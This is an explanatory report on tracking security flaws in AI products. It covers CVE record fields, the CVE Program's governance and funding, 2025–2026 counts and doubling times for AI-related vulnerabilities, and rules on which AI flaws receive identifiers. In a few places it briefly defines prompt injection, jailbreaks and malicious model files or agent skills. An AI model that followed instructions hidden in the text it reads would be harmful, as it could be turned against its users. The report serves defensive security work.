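# Vulnerability management for AI products: how fast CVEs appear and how to track them

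## What a CVE record contains and which products count as AI

Vulnerability management is the routine work of learning which security flaws affect the software and hardware an organisation uses, deciding which to fix first, and tracking those that remain unfixed. Security teams have done this for decades with operating systems, browsers and routers. Many now also have to do it for AI products, meaning software, hardware or hosted services whose main purpose is to build, run or use AI models.

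Much of that work relies on one public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched it in 1999. Each published flaw on the list has a number, so that a product's maker, a scanning tool's maker and a hospital's IT department know they mean the same one.

### Vulnerabilities, advisories and identifiers

The CVE Program, which maintains the CVE list, defined a vulnerability in its 2021 glossary as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. This means someone can read what they should not, change what they should not, or stop the product from working. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is faulty, but the error is not a vulnerability under this definition.

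A CVE record is a public entry that ties one vulnerability to one identifier, such as CVE-2026-53806. The identifier contains a year followed by a serial number, and neither indicates how severe the flaw is. An advisory is a separate notice in which a vendor or an open-source project describes a flaw and its fix. Many AI projects publish their advisories on GitHub, which labels each one with a GHSA identifier. An advisory can come before the CVE record or exist without one.

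CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and publish the records within a stated scope, which for a software company is usually its own products (MITRE, 2023). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) counted more than 460 CNAs in September 2025. MITRE itself covers whatever no other CNA does, including open-source software, according to the CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation* page.

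Under the programme's rules, each CVE identifier should cover one vulnerability, but some CNAs bundle several into a single record. On 2 September 2026, the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, began work on changing the "should" in that rule to "must", with removal from the programme as a possible last sanction. While bundled records remain on the list, the number of CVE records only roughly matches the number of vulnerabilities.

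### One record, field by field

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer for its user. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and also acts as a CNA, published a record for a flaw in it. These are the main fields, taken from GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026), a page in a European vulnerability database:

| Field | Content |
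|---|---|
| Assigner | VulnCheck |
| Date the flaw became public | 28 May 2026 |
| Identifier reserved | 10 June 2026 |
| Record published | 11 June 2026 |
| Record last updated | 23 June 2026 |
| Affected versions | all before 2026.5.12 |
| Weakness type | CWE-367 |
| Severity score | 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) and 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Product name as a CPE | `cpe:2.3:a:openclaw:openclaw:*:*:*:*:*:node.js:*:*` |
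| Package name as a purl | `pkg:npm/openclaw` |
| Vendor advisory | GHSA-vxx3-6hc9-7cc3, on GitHub |
| CISA's assessment, 12 June 2026 | no known exploitation; attack not automatable; total technical impact |

VulnCheck supplied the descriptive fields, and CISA added the last row. According to the version field, OpenClaw 2026.5.12 and later include the fix.

VulnCheck reserved the identifier and published the record within a day, but the flaw had already been public for two weeks, so a team that watched only the CVE list started two weeks late. The reservation date is also a poor guide to when a record will be published. Within seven minutes of reserving this identifier, VulnCheck reserved another for OpenClaw, during a surge of advisories for the agent. That record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026), came out five days after the first.

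An update can also be trivial. Between 11 and 23 June, the only visible change to VulnCheck's entry was the removal of the "patch" label from the link to the GitHub advisory. The CVE Board (2026) heard in January that cleaning up date formats in old records would make many of them appear modified, even though their meaning had not changed. A tool that sends an alert for every modification will therefore send many unnecessary alerts.

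Several of the other fields use standard vocabularies:

- CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a list of weakness types that MITRE maintains. Number 367 covers programs that check something and act on it later, when it may have changed.
- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives a score from 0 to 10 for how severe a vulnerability is in itself. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the formula, and whoever scores the flaw chooses the inputs.
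- CPE, Common Platform Enumeration, is a scheme for naming products. The US standards agency NIST keeps the official dictionary of names.
- A purl, or package URL, names a software package by the place developers download it from, here the npm registry. Ecma International, a standards body, publishes the specification.
- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. It is a separate list rather than a field that the CNA fills in.

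Both severity scores for this flaw start from the same judgements by VulnCheck, that an attacker can reach the product over a network, needs only low-level access and no help from the victim, and can do serious harm. Version 4.0 has an extra input for whether an attack depends on particular conditions at the target. VulnCheck marked such conditions as present, which probably explains most of the gap between the scores. An organisation with a policy of fixing every flaw scored above 8 within a week would treat this one as urgent under only one version.

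Severity is also different from the likelihood of exploitation. EPSS is a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's page shows an EPSS figure of about 0.4% on 11 November.

A copy of the record appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, just over an hour after VulnCheck published it. NIST later marked the copy as analysed, but both scores and the weakness type in it are VulnCheck's. NIST now adds fewer details to records, so their quality depends more on the CNA. GCVE grades CNAs on record quality, and gave VulnCheck 84 out of 100 across the 7,824 records it had published in 180 days.

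### Who runs and pays for the CVE Program

On paper, the CVE Board is in charge, and the CVE Program says it oversees operations and sets strategy. MITRE, as Secretariat, supports the Board and maintains the infrastructure. Below the Board, CISA and MITRE each head a hierarchy of CNAs. Under them, six "Roots", including Google and Red Hat, recruit, train and supervise CNAs. Authorised Data Publishers may add information to records after publication, which is how CISA's assessment got into the OpenClaw record. At its January meeting, the Board also discussed a pilot in which suppliers would add to records whether their own products inherit a flaw from a component. That would help anyone who buys an AI system assembled from dozens of open-source packages.

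CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes the 24-member Board as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final decisions. The Board's minutes partly support this. In January a member asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the Secretariat said it could not provide it, which makes it hard for the Board to oversee MITRE.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* says the US government has been the CVE programme's sole funder for its entire existence. CISA is the sponsor. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its CVE contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* valued the contract at $57.8 million. Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, insisted that the problem had been contract administration, not funding, although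 a MITRE director thanked CISA for finding "incremental funding". The contract also paid for the CWE list of weakness types, as Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Set to Expire* (2025) noted, so a lapse would have affected both that list and CVE identifiers.

The immediate danger has passed. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract, and CSO Online's sources believe the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The amount and terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check how durable the arrangement is. In June 2026 lawmakers were preparing to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

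CISA followed in September with a framework for improving CVE data. It proposes metrics such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often records need correcting. Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that the framework sets no targets or deadlines for these metrics.

Other organizations have prepared for disruption to the CVE system. After the 2025 scare, VulnCheck reserved blocks of identifiers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency developed its own identification scheme. So far, the alternatives mostly rely on CVE numbers. GCVE, for instance, reuses the OpenClaw flaw's CVE number in its own identifier, GCVE-0-2026-53806.

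### The layers of AI products

An agent like OpenClaw sits near the top of a stack, and the typical weaknesses change on the way down. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, sorted published AI flaws into eight overlapping groups. Rearranged by what an organisation actually installs or buys, and starting from the hardware, the layers are roughly these:

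- GPU drivers and their libraries let other software use graphics chips for computation. Nvidia's drivers are the standard example, and errors in handling memory are the usual weakness.
- Frameworks, such as PyTorch, are the code libraries in which developers build and train models. Their characteristic problem is unsafe loading of saved model files.
- Model servers, such as vLLM or Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, load a trained model and answer requests from other programs.
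- Applications put a model to use for people. Langflow, a tool for assembling AI workflows, is one. Much of what goes wrong here is familiar from ordinary web software.
- Agents and coding tools take actions as well as producing text. OpenClaw runs tasks on its user's machine, and Anthropic's Claude Code edits and runs software.
- MCP servers give an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol. GitHub's, for example, connects agents to code repositories. Girnus and colleagues found that more than 60% of the flaws in this layer were injection flaws, in which a program treats input as a command.
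- Hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run on the provider's machines. The customer has no installed version to look up and no patch to apply.

It is not always clear which products count as AI, and GPU drivers and hardware are the hardest to classify. The same driver can be used to train a model or run a video game. Girnus and colleagues counted GPU and hardware flaws as AI flaws, and these made up 51.4% of their total for 2018 to 2025. Excluding them could therefore cut the count from the same data by about half. A general-purpose web library is not an AI product, but a flaw in it can expose an AI chat application that uses it.

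### Flaws in AI, flaws found by AI and flaws written by AI

Headlines use "AI vulnerabilities" for three different kinds of flaw. Some, like the OpenClaw flaw, are in AI products. Others are discovered by AI models and can be in anything from a browser to a water utility's control system. Coding assistants also introduce flaws when they write code, and those belong to the product that contains the code, such as a payroll system.

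The confusion matters most when people quote CVE totals, which cover software of every kind. Mascellino reports more than 67,000 CVE records published in 2026 by 18 September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) lists models that can find vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, among the reasons reports are coming faster. The totals are evidence that people and machines are finding more flaws, but they reveal almost nothing about how secure AI products are.

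A single flaw can belong under all of these headings if an AI tool finds a mistake that another AI tool wrote into an agent. A CVE record names the product, and its optional credits field can list a tool that found the flaw. The OpenClaw record credits only a reporter's username, so it doesn't show whether that person used AI. No standard field records who or what wrote the faulty code. Researchers can therefore use CVE records to count flaws in AI products and to make a partial count of flaws that AI found, but they need other evidence to count flaws in AI-written code.

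### From report to risk register

Several parties handle a flaw in an AI product before an organisation has dealt with it. They usually act in the order below, but it can vary. For example, an advisory may cite a CVE identifier before the CNA has published its record, a situation the CVE Program calls "reserved but public".

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor or to a CNA.
2. The CNA decides whether it qualifies as a vulnerability, reserves an identifier and publishes the CVE record.
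3. Public databases copy the record, and some add details such as a severity score.
4. The vendor publishes an advisory that names the fixed version.
5. A security team looks up the kind of attack involved in a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, which describes techniques used against AI systems.
6. The team checks the affected product and versions against an inventory of what the organisation runs.
7. If there is a match, the team decides how soon to fix it.
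8. The team enters the outcome in the risk register, the organisation's list of its risks, with an owner, a rating, a decision and a review date.

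## How fast vulnerabilities in AI products are disclosed

The number of published vulnerabilities in AI products is growing faster than the total number of CVE records, which more than doubled in 2026. It is hard to say how much faster, because CVE records have no field that marks a product as AI. Security companies and researchers each classify the records in their own way, and their totals for 2025 differ by a factor of almost four.

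### All CVE records

Researchers at NIST and at universities in France and the United States made the most detailed measurement of the whole public CVE list. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), used the list as it stood on 31 October 2026. They also collected 503 statements from AI labs, software makers, government agencies and others about how AI would change the way flaws are found and fixed. They drew seven predictions from these statements and checked them against a decade of records.

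Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records for the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 for the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Records increased in every class of vulnerability and from about two thirds of the largest issuers. But six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two thirds of the increase, or roughly 33,000 records.

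A few organisations account for so much of the growth in CVEs that one organisation's habits can change the total. The Linux kernel team was the third-largest issuer in 2025. According to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026), the team assigns identifiers on the principle that any bug could be a security bug, knowing that some will turn out not to be vulnerabilities. It often publishes nothing for days or weeks and then releases a large batch.

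The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, by one count. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Counts for 2025 also vary, from 48,150 at CVE.ICU to the 49,972 that FIRST gave in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). These differences are small compared with the increase from 2025 to 2026, when the total roughly doubled.

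Severity has risen too. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of scored records with a CVSS score of 7 or more rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. The increase isn't just due to issuers who give high scores publishing more. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share still rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July–October 2026.

Most of that rise seems to be in scores from 7 to 8.9, below the "critical" band that starts at 9. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the critical share has roughly halved as the total has grown. The security company Kaspersky found a similar pattern in the third quarter of 2026. Critical flaws had increased 2.5 times in a year, to about 5,000, while all flaws had increased 2.9 times, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза*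 (2026). A team that treats every score of 9 or above as an emergency therefore has more emergencies than last year, though they are a smaller share of its queue.

The surge is as clear among established vendors as it is in the list. The research group Epoch AI counts only high- and critical-severity records from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apache, to exclude noisy submissions. It found about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before April was about 490.

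### Counts of flaws in AI products

Girnus and colleagues at Trend Micro compiled the longest series for AI products. They used a keyword filter to pick out candidates from the CVE list, then had a language model check each one and attach a confidence score. They drew the figures from their database on 28 January 2026.

| Year | All CVE records | AI records | AI share | Change in AI records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
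| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% | |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% | +13% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% | −3% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% | +178% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% | +6% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% | +22% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% | +129% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% | +35% |

The number of AI vulnerability records grew by 35% in 2025, down from 129% in 2024, according to Girnus and colleagues. This is a slowdown, although they call 2025 a year of "sustained acceleration". AI records still grew about twice as fast as all records, which rose by 17.9% in 2025.

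The growth was concentrated in the newer products. Records for agents rose from 74 to 263 in a year and those for language-model tools from 419 to 756, while GPU and hardware records rose by 22%. AI records of severe flaws, those scored 7 or more, rose from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025, but stayed at about 30% of each year's AI records. Nearly half of the AI records in the full series have no score, so the true share of severe flaws could be much higher.

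For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) built a system of several AI agents in which one proposes a category for each record and another criticises the choice. The system marked about 1.57% of some 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Girnus and colleagues found a larger share, about 3%, over the same years.

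Maugeri also separated ordinary flaws in the software around AI models (1.05% of all records) from flaws involving attacks on AI itself (0.52%), which he matched to a NIST classification of such attacks. Two thirds of the flaws in this narrower count were of kinds security teams already knew from other software.

Kaspersky (2026) counted 935 flaws in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026. That was ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025, which was therefore about 94. Critical flaws rose less, almost fivefold to 119, so their share of the total fell from about a quarter to an eighth.

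Disclosures of flaws in AI-related software rose steeply in 2026. Google's threat intelligence team tracked 2,076 such flaws from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That leaves fewer than 580 for all of 2025. Of the flaws disclosed in 2026, 782 were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Langflow and Flowise, and 212 were in model servers and similar software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

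The Russian security company Solar found 46 flaws in AI services in the third quarter of 2026, up from 15 a year earlier, counting only flaws an attacker can reach over a network, according to CNews' *ГК «Солар»: в ИИ-сервисах на 200% выросло количество уязвимостей* (2026). AI services accounted for 7% of all the network flaws Solar recorded that quarter, up from 5% the quarter before. Seven of the 46 had the maximum severity score of 10.

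The flaws that Google counts as AI-related made up at most 1.2% of CVE records in 2025. The 1,500 or more it counted in the first eight months of 2026 equal at least 2.2% of the roughly 67,000 records published by mid-September. By this rough estimate, AI's share under Google's definition at least nearly doubled, while the total number of records also grew quickly.

### Why the counts disagree

Including or excluding GPU drivers makes the largest identifiable difference to the count. The percentages in the 2026 forecast by Girnus and colleagues imply about 910 GPU and hardware records in 2025 and 750 in 2024. Without them, the AI count would be about 1,220 for 2025, up from 835 the year before. Excluding these records cuts the 2025 total by over 40% but raises its growth from 35% to 46%, because drivers are an older and slower-growing source of flaws.

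That still leaves more than twice as many as Google counted for 2025, probably because the two teams define AI software differently. Solar, for example, includes n8n, a general tool for automating office and IT workflows that many people now use with language models. A definition limited to software that trains or runs a model would exclude it.

Kaspersky's database lists about 94 flaws in "LLMs, AI tools, and plugins" for the last quarter of 2025, while the Trend Micro series averages more than 530 a quarter. Kaspersky's category is evidently much narrower, even though its sources are broad. According to its *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, the database combines CVE records with GitHub's advisories and a Russian government list called BDU, so it can include flaws that have no CVE identifier. Because the two companies count different sets of flaws, Trend Micro's 2025 total and Kaspersky's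 2026 quarterly figure are not directly comparable.

The eight groups in the Trend Micro data overlap, so a memory error in a machine-learning library's GPU code might appear under both frameworks and hardware. Adding the groups together gives 8,204, which overstates the actual total of 6,086 records by 35%.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when most records have nothing to do with AI. About 46,000 of the 2025 records fell outside Trend Micro's AI category. If its method wrongly accepted 1% of records like these, it would add about 460 false entries, more than a fifth of the AI total. The keyword filter can miss AI flaws, because it removes those whose short descriptions don't mention AI before the language model classifies the rest. Maugeri recommends giving classifiers the full advisory text and linked weakness types as well.

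The Trend Micro data appears to contain such errors. Girnus and colleagues list 102 flaws in MCP servers, 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven must date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol only in November 2024, so they were probably misclassified. Seven records hardly affect the total of 6,086, but they make up 7% of the MCP group.

Some jumps are real but are weak evidence about the products themselves. In 2021 the AI count nearly tripled, from 194 to 539, mainly because Google was systematically auditing TensorFlow, its own machine-learning framework, and finding flaws that were already in the code. Girnus and colleagues themselves call the spike artificial. A single popular product can have a similar effect. OpenClaw had more than 200 CVE records in Kaspersky's second-quarter data, which would be over a fifth of Kaspersky's AI total.

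### Doubling times

A doubling time puts growth over different periods on one scale. If a count rises from N₁ to N₂ in t months at a steady rate of growth, it doubles every T months, where

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁)

and ln is the natural logarithm. For the Trend Micro counts of 2024 and 2025, N₂/N₁ is 2,130/1,583, or 1.346. Its logarithm is 0.297, so T is 12 × 0.693 / 0.297, about 28 months. The same calculation for the other series gives very different answers:

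| Series | Counts compared | Months apart | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI records, Girnus and colleagues | 1,583 (2024) and 2,130 (2025) | 12 | 28 months |
| The same without GPUs and hardware | about 835 and 1,220 | 12 | 22 months |
| Network flaws in AI services, Solar | 15 and 46 (third quarters of 2025 and 2026) | 12 | 7.4 months |
| AI-related flaws, Google | under 48 a month (2025) and over 187 a month (January to August 2026) | 10 | 5 months at most |
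| Flaws in AI services, Kaspersky | about 94 and 935 (fourth quarter of 2025, second of 2026) | 6 | 1.8 months |
| All CVE records, ten-month totals, Lbath and colleagues | 39,638 (2025) and 89,749 (2026) | 12 | 10 months |
| All CVE records, single months, Lbath and colleagues | 4,302 (January 2026) and 16,949 (October 2026) | 9 | 4.5 months |

For Google's figures, the interval runs between the midpoints of the two periods.

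The 28-month figure supports the claim that AI flaws, broadly defined, grew faster than the rest of the list in 2025. It predates the 2026 surge and can't be used to estimate growth during it. The rate also varied widely from year to year. The same series gives 8 months for 2020 to 2021, during the TensorFlow audits, then nearly 13 years for 2021 to 2022 and 10 months for 2023 to 2024.

Kaspersky's doubling time of 1.8 months is good evidence of an abrupt change in the first half of 2026, but it is implausible as a forecast. Growth at that rate would multiply the count by 100 in a year, to about 93,500 AI flaws in the second quarter of 2027 alone. That is more than the total number of CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026. The count in the starting quarter was very small, so a few active projects could multiply it.

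Solar's sample is smaller still. Assuming ordinary random variation in the counts, the doubling time has a rough 95% range of 5 to 15 months. The sample is large enough to show growth, but not to show whether the count for AI services grew faster than CVE records in general.

Google's series is the best available guide to vulnerability disclosures in AI products in 2026, because one team appears to have applied one definition over 20 months. But it too may depend heavily on a single product, OpenClaw. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman's account, gregkh, listed 495 CVE records for OpenClaw in the first half of 2026, which ranked it fifth among all vendors. If Google's total includes all of those records, removing them lengthens the doubling time from 5 months to about 7.

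For all CVE records, whether to use a doubling time of 4.5 or 10 months depends on the purpose. Ten-month totals smooth out large batches and seasonal dips, so they suit a team estimating how many more records it will handle in a year. Single months show that growth sped up during 2026, but the doubling time they give depends heavily on which months are compared. Google's team counted 5,045 records in January, 17% more than Lbath and colleagues did, and 10,740 in August, which gives a doubling time of 6.4 months.

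### What is causing the rise

AI-assisted discovery is the explanation people in the industry give most often. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that it drives "a majority of what we're seeing" (quoted in Cornelißen). For example, Mozilla's engineers combined an Anthropic model with their existing testing tools and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single Firefox release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

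The records confirm only a small part of this. Lbath and colleagues counted records for which a system based on a language model, or its operator, was named in the credits or in a list published by a lab or vendor. They found 268 in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, when such records made up 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

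These figures are lower bounds because most records don't name a tool. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that, according to Google's researchers, cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI on their own systems without requesting a CVE identifier. The true number exceeds 2,290 by an unknown amount. However, the share of records crediting AI stayed flat during 2026 while monthly records nearly quadrupled, which doesn't fit easily with AI as the explanation for the increase. Either finders and vendors became less likely to mention their tools, or other causes grew just as fast.

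The breakdown by publisher is better evidence that AI tools contribute to the growth. Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software increased 2.8-fold, compared with at most 1.3-fold in any year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers and bug bounty programmes, increased only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues suggest that owners have gained the most from AI tools because they always had access to their own code. However, their method groups hosting services with owners, which weakens the argument. The owners' figure probably includes GitHub's growth, some of which has a more ordinary cause.

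Backfilling, the publication of new records for flaws that were already public, has raised CVE counts in 2026. GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing that year and went back over older flaws, according to Help Net Security's account of FIRST's mid-year forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the excess over expectations up to April to two organisations that had scaled up dramatically. A backfilled record is useful to a team that runs the affected product, but it doesn't show how many flaws people discovered in the month it was published.

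Backfilling is less likely to explain the later months. The 21 organisations Epoch AI tracks do not include VulnCheck, and it counts GitHub's records only for GitHub's own products. In July, the number of severe flaws in this group still reached five times its earlier peak. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, and greater interest in looking for bugs may explain another part.

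Among vulnerability records that name a finder, Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or groups never credited before received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen for years, reaching 51% in 2025. AI tools may have helped beginners find flaws, but publicity about AI bug-hunting may also have attracted newcomers who would have found flaws without those tools.

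More severe flaws are also being found in old code. Among the records where Lbath and colleagues could tell the code's age, flaws at least ten years old were disclosed between July and October 2026 at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. They could date most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the rest. The increase is consistent with better tools searching code that people had examined for years. It is weaker evidence for AI products, because many are less than ten years old.

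New software and first-time scrutiny probably contribute more to the rise in CVEs for AI products than to the rise in the CVE list as a whole. The Trend Micro count more than doubled in 2024, when companies were rushing to release tools built on language models and before AI systems were credited with more than a handful of CVE records. Recorded flaws in MCP servers rose from none in 2024 to 95 in 2025, mostly because the servers were new.

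In 2025, Pwn2Own, a contest that pays people to break into widely used products, added a category for AI infrastructure at its Berlin event. Girnus and colleagues expected a surge in disclosures to follow, as had happened when the contest added other types of product. More generally, many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

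Kaspersky puts more of the blame on developers, who it says prioritize new features over security. Solar analyst Sergei Belyaev similarly points to rapid releases and products that gained many users before they matured. Both explanations are plausible, and careful design can prevent the types of flaws Kaspersky found, such as weak access control. But vulnerability counts alone are not enough to test either explanation. Showing that AI products are less secure than other software would require comparing flaws per product or per line of code after a similar amount of searching.

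### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

FIRST's forecast for 2026, published on 11 February, had a median of 59,427 CVE records and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST called totals from 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". The 2025 total had landed at the very top of FIRST's range, so the forecasters deliberately made the 2026 interval wide, switching to a method that allows more room above the median than below it.

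FIRST's median forecast from February was far too low. FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000 in June, but the number of CVEs published this year passed that by mid-September. In November it passed 96,000, the year-end total other forecasters were quoting in September. If November and December each match October, the year will end at around 123,600 records, above even the top of FIRST's February interval.

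Reports of the June revision can mislead readers about FIRST's accuracy. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, gives the February median as 59,427 and says that records were running 46.3% above projection by April. Gamblin gives the same percentage in his analysis, but he starts from a February forecast of 43,757. His figures imply about 20,300 records by the end of April. A third of the published median is about 19,800, so the year was almost exactly on course against that median at that point. The large miss came later, as monthly totals climbed through the summer and autumn.

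FIRST's longer-range median forecasts look less accurate than its shorter-range forecast. It expected about 51,000 CVE records in 2027 and 53,300 in 2028. At October's rate, CVE issuers would publish either total in just over three months.

Girnus and colleagues forecast 2,800 to 3,600 CVE records for AI products in 2026, an increase of 31% to 69%. They also suggested that AI products could account for more than 5% of all CVE records. With more than 100,000 records in the year, a 5% share would require over 5,000 AI records, so the two predictions can no longer both come true.

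Trend Micro's forecast for the number of AI vulnerabilities in 2026 will probably prove too low. The forecast range for agents was 350 to 550 for the whole year, and OpenClaw alone had 495 by the end of June. If Trend Micro's AI records outside GPUs and hardware have grown as fast as Google's AI count, they would now total about 4,800 a year, excluding driver flaws. The categories differ, though, so only a 2026 count using Trend Micro's original method would show how far off the forecast was.

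## Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier and which do not

Counts of AI vulnerabilities include only the flaws that someone decided to put on the CVE list. Ordinary coding errors in AI software usually get an identifier. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI application reads, gets one only in some products. Weaknesses of a model itself rarely get one, and the CVE rules exclude most malicious packages.

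### How a CNA decides

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. It uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can treat the same kind of flaw differently and both comply.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope has the first right to assign an identifier, and for a commercial product that is usually the vendor. Anthropic, for example, became a CNA on 28 July 2026, and its scope covers software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). If the supplier isn't a CNA, MITRE can assign an identifier as a "CNA of last resort". It prefers the supplier to make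 the request but accepts one from the finder if the supplier refuses or can't be reached.

If a flaw is already public and the CNA declines to assign an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another CNA to assign an identifier. If the flaw is still secret, a finder who disagrees with the CNA's decision has to start a formal dispute. Under the August revision, a CNA also loses its right of first refusal if it offers no way to request an identifier without terms that interfere with assigning it or publishing the record.

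The next decision is whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The definition covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Other CNAs should agree when the supplier says a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching recommendation for when the supplier denies it.

Default settings often cause disputes, and the August revision added guidance on them. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it gives an attacker direct access or behaves in a way users wouldn't expect. They may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic takes this position on a mode of Claude Code that accepts the tool's edits automatically. If other software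 on the machine runs the edited files, Anthropic considers that the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on.

A CNA should assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is public or soon will be, whether or not a fix exists. If the CNA can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign one anyway, so that people have a name for the problem.

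The number of CVE identifiers depends on whether developers can fix the problems independently. Two mistakes that cause harm only in combination count as one vulnerability. Products that share the same vulnerable code share an identifier, so ten MCP servers built on one faulty library would add one CVE record. Similar mistakes in separate code should get separate identifiers, so ten servers whose developers each made the same mistake would add ten records.

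### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The rules mention AI in only one place, where they bar a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI. A vendor therefore can't refuse an identifier merely because the flaw involves a language model.

More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. Board minutes from the CVE Program (2024) mention a planned series of blog posts on which AI flaws are in scope, and by December its AI working group had written a survey on what was "CVE-able". In January 2025 the CVE Board heard that the group was drafting guidance for CNAs. That October the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. It told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves.

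Applied to five kinds of flaw, the rules and vendors' policies lead to roughly these outcomes:

| Flaw | CVE identifier? | What usually decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in a framework | Yes | Developers can identify and fix a specific error |
| Prompt injection in an application | Sometimes | Whether the attacker gains access or data, and whether the vendor agrees |
| Jailbreak or other weakness of the model | Rarely | Most vendors treat it as a safety problem or a general property of models |
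| Flaw in a hosted service that the vendor fixes alone | Depends on the vendor | Whether the vendor publishes flaws that need no customer action |
| Malicious package, model file or agent skill | Usually no | Whether the attacker altered a legitimate product |

### Ordinary bugs in AI software

A CNA can handle a memory error in a GPU library or a missing permission check in a model server like any other software flaw. The product has a supplier and version numbers, and an upgrade fixes it.

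Conventional flaws in the AI supply chain make up most of the AI-related records in the CVE list. Maugeri found that they account for 1.05% of all records, compared with 0.52% for attacks on AI itself, which works out to about 1,340 and 670 records respectively. He also found that disclosures of attacks on AI began to increase only in 2024, and that some categories in NIST's classification of these attacks were still poorly represented.

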